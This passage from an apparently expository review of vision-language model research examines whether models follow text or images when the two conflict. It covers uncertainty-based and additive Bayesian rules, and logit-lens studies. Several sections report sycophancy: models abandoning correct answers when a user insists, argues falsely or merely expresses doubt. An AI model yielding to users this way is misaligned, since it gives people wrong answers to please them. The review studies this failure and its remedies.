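error on images with text ≲ *a*(image) + [N / (N + M)] *c* + *g*.

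Here *a* is the lowest error the architecture could reach on that kind of data, *c* is the largest possible gap between the model's errors on the two kinds, and *g* shrinks as the total amount of data grows. With 99 text examples for every image example, *c* has a weight of 0.01 in the first bound and 0.99 in the second. The model may therefore be less accurate with images, and they argue that it may come to favour text as a result.

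The argument is suggestive at best. A higher upper bound doesn't mean the actual error is higher, and a higher error on images doesn't by itself make a model follow a false caption. The derivation also treats training as one pass over mixed data, whereas most VLMs start from a pretrained language model and are trained on images later.

Their own remedy also provides evidence against a simple imbalance as the explanation. They fine-tuned two models on only 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only tasks, ordinary visual questions, and visual questions with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text. This barely changes N / (N + M), yet LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and its text preference ratio fell from 85.5% to 20.0%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. The models' original training may have lacked examples of text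 that contradicts the image more than it lacked images.

The fine-tuning slightly lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's scores, by 2 points on questions without added text and almost 5 on questions with matching text. When Deng and colleagues left the text-only examples out of the training data, models tended to reject text whether or not it was true. The benefit carried over unevenly to tasks outside the training data. Averaged over the three kinds of text, Qwen2-VL-7B gained 8 points on documents and 3 on maths, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained 5 on documents and less than 1 on maths.

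### When a user argues for the wrong answer

Those tests use short descriptions that nobody argues for, but in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a user insists on the wrong answer. The researchers started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven models answered correctly, so every model began at 100% accuracy.

For each question they chose as the target the wrong option that the models had found most plausible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four messages in favour of it. Take a photograph in which the highest bird is flying, with "sitting" as the target:

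- **Repetition** insists that the answer is "sitting", however one looks at it.
- **Logical appeal** misdescribes the picture, citing folded wings and a lack of motion blur.
- **Credibility appeal** makes similar claims in the voice of a data scientist who has run image-analysis tools.
- **Emotional appeal** dwells on how calm and restful the bird looks.

Each message also states that the answer is the target option, not the correct one. Human reviewers removed unclear messages, and Gemini wrote replacements. After one message, average accuracy across all models and strategies was 51.7%. The table gives accuracy (%) by strategy for eight of the models, and the average after up to four rounds.

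| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 50.1 |
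| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 55.6 | 18.3 |

The first message caused most of the drop in score. Later rounds could only lower it further, because the researchers stopped asking a question once the model got it wrong and did not test whether it would recover. Here too, a model that answered well at first did not necessarily keep its answers when contradicted. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 86.7% of the original 2,000 questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o, but kept only 18.3% of its correct answers to the end.

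InternVL3-8B became less confident even on questions where it kept the correct answer. Its confidence in that answer exceeded 99% on 84.9% of these questions at the start, but on only 38.8% after four rounds.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that repetition works best on commercial models and logical appeals work best on open ones. Their results support the claim about open models better than the claim about commercial ones. Repetition was by far the most effective strategy against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was the least effective against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o mini gave way to every strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, also wrote the messages, which may have affected the results.

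As a simple defence, a line in the system prompt asked the four commercial models to examine the image carefully and answer consistently with it. This raised average accuracy after one message by 4 to 9 points. GPT-4o mini's accuracy against repetition roughly doubled, to 33.2%, but it still abandoned about two in three correct answers.

### Sycophancy or misread evidence?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. A model that abandons a correct answer may be sycophantic, or it may be treating the user's statement as information about the picture, as a person might when a friend with better eyesight disagrees. Better vision should help a model that trusts the user's statement too much, but it won't help one that agrees regardless of what the image shows.

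GPT-4o's results look like deference. It kept about 80% or more of its answers when the message offered invented visual details, but 26% when the message only insisted. Insistence contains less information about the bird, so a model weighing evidence should have been swayed less by it. The larger open models fit the evidence explanation better, since false details swayed them more than insistence did.

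Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, added tentative opinions, such as "I think the answer is yes, but I'm really not sure", to yes-no questions. They tested each question with the image and, separately, with a written description containing the same answer. The opinions changed the models' answers more often with images than with descriptions. GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers with images and 7.5% with descriptions, while InternVL2-Llama3-76B changed 13.1% and 0.1%.

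Those figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because they count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right. Models initially made more mistakes with images, so they had more to correct. But the gap is still real when models are given a false opinion. Out of a possible 800 points, InternVL2-Llama3-76B fell from 683 to 440 with the image and stayed at 795 with the description.

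Pi and colleagues attribute the gap to low confidence in images. When they reduced the resolution to a sixteenth, the share of changed answers rose, as this explanation predicts, but only from 19.5% at full resolution to 22.2% for InternVL2-8B and from 18.6% to 22.3% for LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B.

Another of their results is hard to explain by poor vision. After the model had given a correct answer, the user replied, without giving a reason, "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." InternVL2-8B's score fell to 313 with images and to 128 with written descriptions that stated the answer. With descriptions, it had scored at least 765 when the user's opinion came in the same message as the question. InternVL2-Llama3-76B's score didn't change in the same test with descriptions, so deference to the user varies greatly even between related models.

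Models were also more likely to change their answers in response to correct opinions than false ones. A correct opinion changed 34.4% of Qwen2-VL-7B's wrong answers, while a false one changed 13.0% of its right answers. A model that agreed indiscriminately would show similar rates, so Qwen2-VL-7B's own reading of the image affects whether it changes its answer. It may check the opinion against the image, or it may just have been less certain of its wrong answers.

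Fine-tuning can remove this openness to correction. After Pi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B to stick to the truth when users mislead it, false opinions changed only 0.55% of its right answers, but correct opinions changed only 6.2% of its wrong ones. The model had mostly learned to keep its first answer. It would still have scored well on the persuasion test by Zhang, Ding and colleagues, because every message in that test is false.

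A second method avoided much of the loss. Pi and colleagues trained the model to describe the image in words, then consider whether the user's opinion is misleading or corrective before answering. False opinions changed 3.5% of right answers, and correct ones changed 28.9% of wrong answers. In their timing test, this kind of step-by-step answering took about three and a half times as long. Training was essential, because false opinions changed 35.1% of right answers when they prompted the untrained model to follow the same steps.

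Both explanations therefore seem to hold, in proportions that differ between models. Low confidence in images makes models yield more often, but they can also yield when the user offers no new evidence and merely insists or expresses doubt. None of these experiments varies only who makes the claim. A test that attributed the same false sentence to a caption, a stranger and the user would measure deference more cleanly.

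### Where the image wins

Several results contradict the general preference for text that Deng and colleagues' phrase suggests. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) built five sets of mismatched image-text pairs by editing the text with rules or by hand. The sets cover whether two nodes of a graph are connected, whether a function is convex, the roots of a polynomial, physics and chemistry questions, and spatial relations in photographs. For example, a plot shows one set of roots while the equation beside it has another. The researchers prompted the model to use both sources.

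Bias here is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly when the image and text agreed. A positive value means the model followed the image more often than the text. Values are rounded.

| Model | Photographs | Science | Convexity | Roots | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +7 | +19 | −65 | +42 | +52 |
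| GPT-4o mini | −55 | −42 | −54 | +57 | +23 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | −72 | −46 | −54 | −29 | −8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | −74 | −44 | −40 | −29 | +38 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −72 | +6 | −8 | −44 | +38 |

Within most tasks, models followed the text on easy questions and shifted towards the image on hard ones. For polynomials, for example, they relied on the equation at degree one and increasingly on the plot from degree two upwards. On graphs with 32 or more edges, most models followed only the image. However, difficulty had no consistent effect on the Qwen models' answers about convexity, and many answers to hard science questions were simply wrong.

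"Difficulty" here mostly refers to the text. The plots mark the roots in red, so reading them off takes similar effort at any degree, while solving the equation gets much harder as the degree rises. Likewise, each extra edge complicates the table of numbers that describes a graph. The models seem to rely less on whichever source has become harder to use, which in other tasks could be the image.

How well a model handles each source alone partly explains the results in the table. GPT-4o found the roots 99% of the time from the plot and 35% from the equation, and it favoured the plot. In the photograph task, each of the other four models recognised a true statement from the picture alone at most 36% of the time, and all four strongly favoured the text. But GPT-4o judged convexity almost equally well from the expression (94%) and the plot (93%), yet it favoured the expression by 65 points. Qwen2-VL-72B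 also favoured the expression, even though it did better with the plot.

Part of the preference also comes from forcing the model to choose. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues let the model answer "mismatch", GPT-4o distinguished conflicting pairs from matching ones with 68% to 87% accuracy, depending on the task, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 50% to 59%.

Hua and colleagues found a bias towards images even when the question asked for the text. They tested four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. When the caption and picture conflicted, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy in reporting the caption than in reporting the picture. Most of the wrong answers named what the other source showed, so these two models were often answering from the image when asked about the caption. LLaVA-1.5 erred towards the caption on two of the five datasets. Qwen2.5-VL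 did so on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are tiny, but was otherwise fairly balanced.

Newer models that also accept audio often favour the image. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten such "omni-modal" models a sentence, a picture and a sound, each on a different subject, and asked which option best described what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten chose the picture's subject more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 82% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 72% of the time and the sentence's subject 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the sentence's subject 52% of the time, but preferred the picture's when the sound was removed.

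Yan and colleagues present this as a break with the text dominance of earlier VLMs. Their test can't establish that, because both the models and the test differ from earlier work, and they didn't run any earlier VLMs on their test. Its text doesn't have to contradict the image, since a sentence such as "the bird is squawking" makes no claim about the accompanying picture of a car. The question also asks for the main subject, and the picture may be a natural choice for that.

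Gemini 2.5 Flash was included in both this test and the persuasion test. It was among the eight models that favoured the picture over an unrelated sentence, yet it kept only 27% of its correct answers, on average, after one false message from a user. The settings weren't identical, since Zhang, Ding and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, but the contrast suggests that text dominance can vary within a single model. It is best documented in open models and cheaper commercial ones from 2024 and 2025, when the text claims to describe the picture and supplies an answer to the question. It weakens or reverses when the text is unrelated to the picture or hard to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for pictures is therefore poor evidence that it would still answer from the picture when given a false caption.

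## What decides whether the model follows the text or the image?

Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the source they had been more certain about. Later work developed this finding into formulas that predict a model's choice from how it answers when given each source alone.

### Relative uncertainty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, created conflicts between pictures and texts and varied the difficulty of each separately. Their main dataset has 400 sets of questions about the colour of a shape. Each set has 14 pictures, ranging from one large shape on a white canvas to a small one partly hidden among 70 others, and three texts that state or imply the same wrong colour. The easiest text says, for example, that the triangle is blue. The next says that the triangle is the same colour as a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue. The hardest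 compares the triangle to a real-world object, such as a US mailbox, whose colour the model has to recall.

They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer token, H = −Σ *p* log *p*. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one word, and about 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. They ran each question with the text alone and with the image alone, which gives two entropies, H_T and H_V. The relative uncertainty is

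U = 2(H_T − H_V) / (H_T + H_V).

U runs from −2 to 2, and a negative value means the model was more certain of its answer from the text. For example, U is −1 when H_T = 0.3 and H_V = 0.9.

The tests covered six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families and used only examples that a model answered correctly from either source alone. In all six, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as U rose. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, about the shape and material of solid objects, and on four tasks from an existing benchmark.

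The curves differ in where they cross 50%, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the balance point. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, so they still followed the image when they were somewhat more certain of the text. The LLaVA models' balance points were near or above zero. Qwen2.5-VL had a lower balance point than Qwen2-VL, but Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall because it was better at reading these pictures, so more of the examples favoured the image to begin with.

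Zhang, Wang and colleagues interpret the balance point as a model's inherent preference, separate from how well it reads each source. But "inherent" is too strong. The balance points moved considerably between datasets, so each one describes a model's preference on a certain kind of question.

The same group used the logit lens to see which answer led at each layer, and counted how often the lead switched between the text's answer and the image's. In LLaVA-1.6-7B it switched 1.43 times on average when U was within 0.5 of the balance point, and 0.71 times otherwise. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged only 0.35 switches when the text described a different shape and so didn't conflict with the picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that this oscillation explains why models waver between the sources. However, small changes at each layer are enough to swap the leader when two scores are nearly equal,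 so the switching may just be a result of the scores being close. The group didn't alter any layer to test whether the switches affect the answer.

### Deriving an additive rule

A model whose choice shifts with uncertainty could be blending the two sources or picking the less uncertain one. It might follow the text because the text is strong evidence or because the model gives text extra weight. Barua and colleagues derived a formula that distinguishes these possibilities. It predicts *s*, the log-odds of the text's answer over the image's answer when the model has both sources.

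**Bayes' rule.** The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one answer than under the other. In logarithms, with the question *q* as background throughout,

s = log [ P(*t*, *v* | text answer) / P(*t*, *v* | image answer) ] + π₀.

The last term is the prior, π₀ = log [ P(text answer) / P(image answer) ]. It measures how strongly the model favors the text answer over the image answer when given only the question.

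**Independence.** Suppose that, once the true answer is fixed, what the text says gives no further information about what the image shows. Then P(*t*, *v* | answer) = P(*t* | answer) × P(*v* | answer), and the logarithm splits into a sum:

s = e_T + e_V + π₀.

Here e_T is the evidence from the text, log [ P(*t* | text answer) / P(*t* | image answer) ], and e_V is the same expression for the image. Each is positive when it favors the text's answer and negative when it favors the image's. The assumption would fail for a caption written from the same blurred photograph, because the caption and the photograph would share errors and the sum would count some evidence twice.

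**Measurement.** Nobody can read e_T directly from a model, but its log-odds with the text alone are s_T = e_T + π₀. Subtracting the prior gives e_T = s_T − π₀, and likewise e_V = s_V − π₀. Substituting both into the sum gives

s = s_T + s_V − π₀,

where the subtraction is needed because s_T and s_V each include the prior.

**Weights.** So far, each source shifts the log-odds as much in combination as it does alone. Real models may overweight or underweight a source, so Barua and colleagues add two constants for each model and dataset:

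s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀.

They call the ratio β_T/β_V the integration bias. A ratio above 1 means that the model gives text evidence more weight than image evidence.

Take the blue strawberry with the caption that calls it green. Suppose that the caption alone favours "green" by 4, the picture alone favours "blue" by 2, and the model has no prior preference between those two colours. Suppose also that it gives the text a weight of 0.6 and the image a weight of 1. Then

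s = 0.6 × 4 + 1 × (−2) + 0 = 0.4,

and "green" gets 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or 60%, of the probability that the two answers share. The caption wins even though the model gives the image more weight, because the caption supplies twice as much evidence. If a vaguer caption halves e_T to 2, then *s* falls to −0.8 and the share of "green" drops to 31%.

### How well does the rule predict?

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 conflicts. They took 1,000 questions about documents and 1,000 about photographs from Deng and colleagues' dataset, and added 765 about real-world scenes such as traffic. The four main models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. The researchers used six levels of blur for each picture and six levels of word replacement for each passage, from no words to all of them replaced with random ones, which gave 36 versions of every conflict.

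They fitted the weights only on the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded, then tested them on new examples from the other 25, in which both were degraded. A rule that only reproduced the separate effects of blur and word noise could fail on these examples.

The table gives R² for this rule and four alternatives. An R² of 1 means a rule predicts *s* perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

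| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Same, plus an interaction between sources | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Same, with a free prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

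The interaction term, which lets the effect of the passage depend on how clear the image is, adds almost nothing. This supports the independence assumption as a description of how these models behave. A random forest, which can capture complicated patterns, also did little better with the same measurements. Gemma3-4B's lower score therefore probably reflects influences that the separate text and image measurements miss and that a more elaborate formula is unlikely to recover.

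Barua and colleagues take the poor result for the top row, "follow the more confident source", as evidence that models blend the two sources. But their own rule has two fitted weights, while the top row has none. A fairer comparison is between the top row and the second row, which adds the sources and also has no fitted weights. Adding does better by 0.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but by only about 0.03 for the other three models, and on real-world scenes it does slightly worse for all three. A second measure, how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed ones, favours adding in all four models. Blending is still the better-supported account, but a stronger test would compare it with a version of "follow the more confident source" that has its own fitted scale.

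If the weights only summarise one kind of damage, they should fail on another kind. To check this, the researchers blacked out growing fractions of the picture and rewrote the passages so that they stayed fluent but gave weaker support. For a question about a skier's equipment, the original passage describes the brand name Rossignol as clearly visible. Later versions mention partial lettering, then a well-known French brand, and finally no brand. The researchers remeasured e_T and e_V on these inputs but kept the old weights. R² stayed within 0.021 of the value for newly fitted weights, and the old weights did slightly better for three of the four models.

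### Strong text or a bias towards text?

Under the rule, a model can follow the text because the text evidence is stronger or because the model gives text more weight. With intact inputs, the average text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the average image evidence for all four models on all three datasets. This is expected because the passages state an answer, while the model has to work one out from the image. Whether text or images got more weight varied by model. Qwen3.5-4B gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images, and GLM-4.6V-Flash was similar. Gemma3-4B weighted the two about equally on two datasets and favoured text on the third (1.27), while Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text 1.06 to 1.45 times the weight of images.

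Qwen3.5-4B follows the text even though its weights favour images. The last two columns show its average evidence multiplied by its weights.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Text evidence | Image evidence | β_T | β_V | Weighted text | Weighted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | −3.03 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 2.36 | −2.48 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | −3.01 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 2.61 | −2.28 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.77 | −1.65 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 2.27 | −1.17 |

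The image contributes slightly more than the text on documents, but the text contributes slightly more on photographs and nearly twice as much on real-world scenes. The model's actual preference shifts from image to text in the same order. The weight it gives each source changes little, so most of the shift comes from the evidence, above all from how little the model extracts from pictures of real-world scenes. The words in a document image give a clear answer when they are legible, but a blur of only two pixels moved the model from the image's answer to the text's.

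Larger versions had the same or a weaker bias towards text. The ratio was 0.97 to 1.03 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.80 to 0.90 for Gemma3-12B, while Qwen3.5-9B's was almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's. Some of the smaller biases also depend on how the weights are fitted. When Barua and colleagues fitted them to averages over many examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio on real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09, but Qwen3.5-4B's ratios barely changed.

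Barua and colleagues conclude that "blind faith in text" is largely due to stronger text evidence. This is correct under their definitions, but e_T measures how far a passage moves the model, which may be further than the passage justifies. A model that treats every caption as nearly certain would have a large e_T and could still have a ratio of 1, in which case the rule would attribute its mistakes to strong evidence. The finding therefore doesn't explain why a single unsupported sentence moves these models so much.

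The rule also suggests why Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the balance point moves. Suppose a model weights images 1.5 times as heavily as text, has no prior preference and considers only two answers. The sources balance when e_T is 3 and e_V is −2, and also when e_T is 6 and e_V is −4. The relative uncertainty, calculated from the entropies, is −0.63 in the first case and −1.36 in the second. The weights are the same in both cases, but the balance point is closer to zero when the model is less certain overall, so it can move without a change in the model's bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw a shift in this direction when they compared their more uncertain examples with the rest.

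### What the rule leaves out

*s* compares only two answers, as any logit difference does, and the format of those answers can distort it. Gemma3-4B tended to begin its replies with a capital letter, and in a check of 90 examples, the median combined probability of the two lower-case candidates was about 3 in 100 million. Starting the reply with "The answer is" raised this to about 60%, so the researchers used that opening whenever Gemma was given the text, the image or both. To measure its prior, they used a different opening that referred to its prior knowledge.

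To compare *s* with ordinary answers, Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two options. They asked each question twice with the options swapped and kept the 75% to 80% of cases where the model gave the same answer both times. The choice matched the sign of *s* in 75% to 82% of these cases, and in 82% to 94% when *s* was furthest from zero, so the rule is less reliable when *s* is near zero. Applying it to a new image also requires first running the model on each source separately.

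The largest gap concerns conflicts with stored knowledge. If the input is only a picture of a blue strawberry and a question, the rule predicts nothing, because Barua and colleagues define e_V as the image-only score minus the prior, so the two always add up to the model's score. A real test would strengthen or weaken the prior while keeping the image evidence fixed, which they didn't do. The rule also may not hold for every model. When they let the prior have its own weight, the fitted weight was near 1 for three models, as Bayes' rule requires, but 0.53 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B. All the models they fitted are small, and commercial models usually don't provide the probabilities that the method needs.

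### Do models weigh sources as well as they could?

The additive rule describes how models combine sources but allows any weights. Research on human perception provides a standard for setting them. When people estimate a quantity from two noisy senses, they often weight each sense in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for text estimates and 0.10 for image estimates, the precisions are 400 and 100, so by this standard the text should get 80% of the weight.

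*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) applied this standard to nine models. The models used text, an image or both to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line or the distance between the ends of a maze path. The text and image described the same thing, so the test measured whether a second source helps. Llama-4 Maverick was most accurate with both sources on all three tasks that had images. GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect with text alone but used the images inefficiently, so high accuracy didn't guarantee that a model weighted the sources well.

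Ma and colleagues also blurred the images and varied the instructions or the amount of earlier context to see whether models relied more on their expectations when they should. Capable models often did. But their score counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny adjustment scores as well as a large one. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) also measured the size of the change, testing six VLMs on sources that disagreed. As reliability changed, the models shifted the weight they gave each source in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many answers just copied the text.

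Xie and Alanwar's tests of robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, suggest one way in which training can distort the weights. One policy carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. In a scene where the layout also identified the task, it followed a changed instruction on 0% of trials. The instruction had given no information there that the layout didn't, and the policy had come to ignore it. A second family of policies followed the changed instruction on 28% of the same trials, so the outcome depends on how a policy is trained. The tests didn't show that VLMs acquire their weights in this way, but it would fit Deng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to change which source a model followed.

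### Opposite patterns on arithmetic and charts

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that whether making the image harder to read matters more than doing the same to the text depends on the task. If a model had one fixed bias, the same source should matter more on every task. For arithmetic conflicts, they drew one word problem as an image of text and paired it with a different problem in ordinary text, so one source might lead to 18 and the other to 3. The problems came from the GSM8K (1,319 problems) and SVAMP (300) collections. For chart conflicts, they paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different number for the same question. In one example, California's 2019 poverty rate is 11.8 in the chart and 14.8 in the report.

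They then damaged one source in steps and left the other clean. At the heaviest level, they blurred the image, added noise and lowered its contrast, or they deleted or replaced about 35% of the text's characters. The preference score is the same kind of quantity as *s*. The table gives the median shift towards the clean source from no damage to heavy damage.

| Model | GSM8K, image damaged | GSM8K, text damaged | Charts, image damaged | Charts, report damaged |
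|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

On GSM8K and SVAMP, damage to the text mattered more for five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed almost no difference on GSM8K and reacted somewhat more to damage to the image on SVAMP. On charts, damage to the image mattered more for all six. The pattern remained when Ghosh and colleagues replaced each chart with a picture of a plain table of the same numbers, so the charts' bars and axes weren't responsible.

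They also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, using only the models' generated answers. On charts, both models reacted far more when the image was damaged than when the report was damaged. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both already favoured the chart so strongly that damaging the report could hardly push them further towards it. Even with a lightly damaged chart, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the report in only 3.5% of the answers that matched one of the sources, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 14.4%.

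Only GPT-5.6-Luna took the arithmetic test. It reacted more to damage to the text, shifting 61 percentage points towards the image, than to damage to the image, which shifted it 32 points towards the text. Only 189 of the 300 items gave usable answers throughout. Of the commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna has therefore shown both patterns, and Gemini-3.5-Flash has shown only the chart pattern. Among the open models, InternVL2-8B showed the opposite pattern on charts in its generated answers.

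### Can one rule produce both patterns?

In the additive rule, damaging the image changes only e_V, and damaging the text changes only e_T. The two shifts that Ghosh and colleagues measured would then be

shift when the image is damaged = β_V × (image evidence lost),

shift when the text is damaged = β_T × (text evidence lost).

A model with fixed weights can therefore produce both patterns if the damage removes different amounts of evidence. The strawberry example used weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for images. If damaging the text of an arithmetic problem removes 4 units of evidence and damaging the image removes 1, the shifts are 2.4 and 1, so the text matters more. If damaging the report in a chart conflict removes 2 units and damaging the chart removes 3, the shifts are 1.2 and 3, so the image matters more.

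Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model that both groups tested. Barua and colleagues found that it weighted text and images almost equally on all three of their datasets. If those weights also apply to the tests in the table, the shifts imply that damage removed about 1.8 times as much evidence from the chart as from the report, and slightly less from the GSM8K image than from the text. Both figures are plausible because charts have small labels that blur easily, like the documents that two pixels of blur made hard to read, while large printed text survives better.

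One kind of damage might destroy more information than the other, so Ghosh and colleagues divided each shift by the accuracy the model lost when it had only the damaged source. The reversal remained, with text still mattering more for five models on arithmetic and images for all six on charts. This counts against the idea that chart images simply became less legible, but it doesn't rule out the additive rule. Accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, while evidence also includes how strongly the model favours it. A model can lose much of its confidence and still answer correctly, or get the answer wrong after losing very little.

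Another problem with the arithmetic scores is that the preference score covers only the final number, with no working before it, whereas the models could work step by step when they generated answers. A small model can rarely judge the answer to a word problem without working. Four of the six models' scores changed by less than 0.1 when the GSM8K image was damaged, perhaps because the clean image had given them almost no immediate evidence for its answer. The accuracy figures presumably came from worked answers, in which case the correction compares two different abilities.

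The arithmetic conflicts also fit the theory less well. The derivation assumes one question with two possible answers, but a model given two unrelated word problems has to select which one to solve. The prompt affects that selection. An earlier prompt presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment. When Ghosh and colleagues instead labeled them neutrally as Source A and Source B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's extra sensitivity to damaged text fell from 0.81 to 0.06, although the other models changed less and in different directions. The additive rule has to represent such a change as a change in the evidence or in the weights, but it doesn't predict which.

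The additive rule can explain the reversal, but nobody has shown that it does. Testing it would require measuring a model's scores with the text alone, the image alone and the question alone at each level of damage, which is straightforward for open models. If one pair of weights then predicted the model's choices on both tasks, the reversal would come from the evidence. If the weights had to differ between tasks, the task itself would affect how much weight the model gives each source. Barua and colleagues propose the same kind of measurement for Pezeshkpour and colleagues' finding that models rely more on the image as the text gets harder.

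## Does the model fail to see, or does it see and answer otherwise?

The additive rule estimates the strength of the image evidence from the model's output, so it can't show why that evidence is weak. When a model labels a blue strawberry red, the vision encoder or the alignment layer may have lost the colour before it reached the language model. Alternatively, the colour may have reached the language model but been outweighed by the prior or a claim in the prompt. Both failures produce the same answer, but a better encoder would fix only the first. Fixing the second requires changing how the language model uses the image.

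### Blue bananas in ten models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that the model sees the evidence and answers otherwise. They use "arbitration" to mean how a model settles on one of two competing answers. They tested ten open models on pictures from Visual CounterFact, 493 with altered colours and 727 with altered sizes. Most of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the largest has 72 billion, far more than the models in most work of this kind.

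They first applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt and compared the scores of the image's answer ("blue" for a blue banana) and the prior's answer ("yellow") at each layer. Among the smaller models, the layer at which the image's answer took a stable lead ranged from 36% of the way through the network in DeepSeek-Janus to 71% in Qwen2-VL. An early lead didn't make a model more reliable. The image's answer took the lead at similar depths in LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2, 60% and 66%, but it was ahead at the final layer for 96% of colour pictures in the first and only 58% in the second.

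Three of the model families included a larger version.

| Model family (colour pictures) | Image's answer ahead at the final layer | Depth of the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 8B → 26B | 58% → 87% | 66% → 37% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B → 72B | 75% → 96% | 71% → 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B → 13B | 91% → 91% | 42% → 52% |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models commit to the image's answer earlier, but this holds for only two of the three model families. The gains in the first column also contrast with the counting tests by Vo and colleagues, in which larger models gave familiar answers more often. Size may help a model report a colour it can read directly without helping it count legs.

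The percentages in the table come from comparing scores, not from counting the model's actual answers. In a later test on 293 of the same colour pictures, InternVL2-8B was 83.6% accurate before any intervention, far above 58%. The scores therefore seem to overstate how often this model fails, and perhaps how much it gains from scale.

Next, the researchers checked whether the model represented the colour more weakly when it followed the prior. They measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one, at a layer before the crossover. If the model had lost the colour, this distance should be smaller in the failures, where it followed the prior, than in the successes. The average distance in successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average in failures, depending on the model. Of the ten models, six showed no statistically significant difference,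 three had larger distances in the failures, and only LLaVA-1.5-7B had smaller ones, as expected if the colour had been lost.

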